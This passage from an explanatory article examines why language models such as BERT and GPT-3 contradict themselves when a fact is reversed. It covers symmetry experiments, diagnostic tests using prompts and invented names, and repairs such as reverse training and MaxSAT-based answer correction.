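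Kassner and colleagues found that BERT had learned a cruder rule than the two these scores suggest, namely that the order of the names rarely matters. It applied this rule even where the order did matter. Half of the relations in the training text linked entities at random and weren't symmetric, yet BERT reversed nearly all of those facts too. When the researchers added relations with plenty of evidence against symmetry, BERT recognised only 14.85% of the new test facts as non-symmetric. When they added similar evidence to the inverse test, accuracy fell from 87% to 17%.

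BERT is now eight years old, and Kassner and colleagues warn that training on much more text might give a different result. The experiment still shows how a consistency test can mislead. A model that ignores the order of the names will answer consistently on every sibling fact, but it will also accept "Ben is a parent of Ann" because Ann is a parent of Ben. A tester can catch this error by including some asymmetric relations.

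Kassner and colleagues also tested BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, after training on ordinary text. For *shares borders with*, the better of the two gave 152 consistent completions and 2 inconsistent ones. For the relative sizes of countries, it gave 54 consistent and 99 inconsistent. The model may have memorised the border facts rather than learned a rule, because many of them appear in ordinary text in both directions. Sentences that compare the sizes of two countries are probably rarer, so a model has fewer to memorise.

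### A sequence of tests

The tester first checks whether the model's answers disagree more often between the two directions than between paraphrases of a question in one direction. If they don't, direction may have no effect to explain. If they do, four further tests can narrow down the cause.

The tester can state the fact in the prompt, writing "Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona" and then asking whether Diego has a sibling named Raul. If the model answers correctly, it can reverse a fact it has just read, so its earlier error probably came from recall. If it fails, it has trouble with the rule or the wording. When Berglund and colleagues put their invented facts in the prompt, along with three worked examples, GPT-3 models reversed 97% to 100% of them, but almost none when they had to rely on training. The test should also include asymmetric facts, because some models agree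 with any reversal.

**Letting the model reason first** might help, and Zhu and colleagues' theory suggests why. If a model learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" separately, training doesn't raise the probability of C directly after A. But if the model writes B first, it has been trained on each step. In the same way, a model asked about Raul can work back from Diego, which is easier in a yes-or-no question because the question supplies Diego's name. In a generation test, the model has to produce the name itself. GPT-5 evidently often managed this, since reasoning cut its gap from 9 points to 2. Reasoning can also correct careless errors, so an improvement alone doesn't prove that the fact was stored in only one direction.

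The tester repeats the first test with the fact still in the prompt, but replaces the real names with invented ones that the model has never seen. If the gap between the two directions appears with real names and disappears with invented ones, familiarity with the names is influencing the answers. If the gap remains, the wording or the order of the question is a likelier cause.

One test fine-tunes an open model and varies how often each partner's name appears in the fine-tuning data. The tester invents several hundred couples and writes many extra sentences about one partner in each, on unrelated subjects such as work or hobbies. The sentences stating the marriage put the more common name first for half of the couples and the rarer name first for the other half.

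| Explanation | Marriage text puts the common name first | Marriage text puts the rare name first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-directional learning | Better with the common name first | Better with the rare name first |
| Familiarity with the name | Better with the common name first | Better with the common name first |

Only the couples in the last column separate the two explanations. He and colleagues' data can't, because they don't show which order the training text used for each fact. Every couple also needs the same number of marriage sentences. Otherwise, a difference in how well the model learned the marriages could look like an effect of the names. In one of Kassner and colleagues' experiments, a small version of BERT recalled about 80% of facts that appeared 100 times in training and almost none that appeared fewer than 15 times.

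### What repairs reveal

If a repair targets one cause and the contradictions disappear, that cause was probably important, but many repairs affect several causes at once. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary text and a copy with the word order reversed. The reversal keeps chosen phrases such as names intact, so "Diego Maradona has a brother, Raul Maradona" becomes roughly "Raul Maradona, brother a has Diego Maradona". These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computing.

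One-directional learning predicts this result, because the reversed copy supplies the missing direction. But the reversed copy makes Raul come first as often as Diego across the whole training text, so it would also help if the problem were the model's familiarity with famous names in first position. A more selective repair would reverse only the sentences that state the tested facts.

Symmetry-aware training teaches a model which sentences can be reversed. Yuan and Vlachos trained RoBERTa this way, using a measure of sentence similarity that depends on the order of the two sentences, because standard measures give the same value in either order. The training succeeded, but performance on a general test of inference fell by between 5.8% and 21.5%, depending on the method.

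The experiment doesn't show whether learning the rule reduces contradictions in facts recalled from memory. A tester could find out by training a model on the rule with invented names and then asking about real siblings again. If the contradictions became rarer, a missing rule was part of the problem. If the model reversed every fact given in the prompt but still contradicted itself about the Maradonas, the problem was more likely recall.

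A third kind of repair revises the model's answers without changing the model. Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, asked two models true-or-false questions about the parts of 100 objects, such as whether an egg's shell surrounds its yolk. They gave each model's answers, and its confidence in each one, to a program called a MaxSAT solver. The solver looks for the set of answers that best fits the model's confidence while obeying rules about symmetric, inverse, asymmetric and transitive relations.

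Before the repair, GPT-3 broke the symmetry rule in 66% of the cases where it applied and the inverse rule in 71%. Afterwards, both figures were zero because the repair enforces both rules. Accuracy on all the questions rose from 54% to 70% for GPT-3 and from 59% to 79% for a second model, Macaw. The models' confidence evidently contained useful information that was not reflected in their separate answers, as we would expect if many of the errors were borderline. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from symmetry and inverses, because the solver applied all four kinds of rule together.

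After the repair, GPT-3's answers were perfectly consistent, but 30% of them were still wrong. A solver can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose Diego and Raul are siblings, and a model is 60% confident that Diego has a sibling named Raul but only 30% confident that Raul has a sibling named Diego. It answers yes to the first question and no to the second, so one answer is right. If the solver considers only this pair, it has to make both answers yes or both no. The average confidence is 45%, so it changes the yes to a no, and both answers are now wrong. In Gu and colleagues' test, a model that answered "false" to every question would have obeyed all four kinds of rule and scored 41%.
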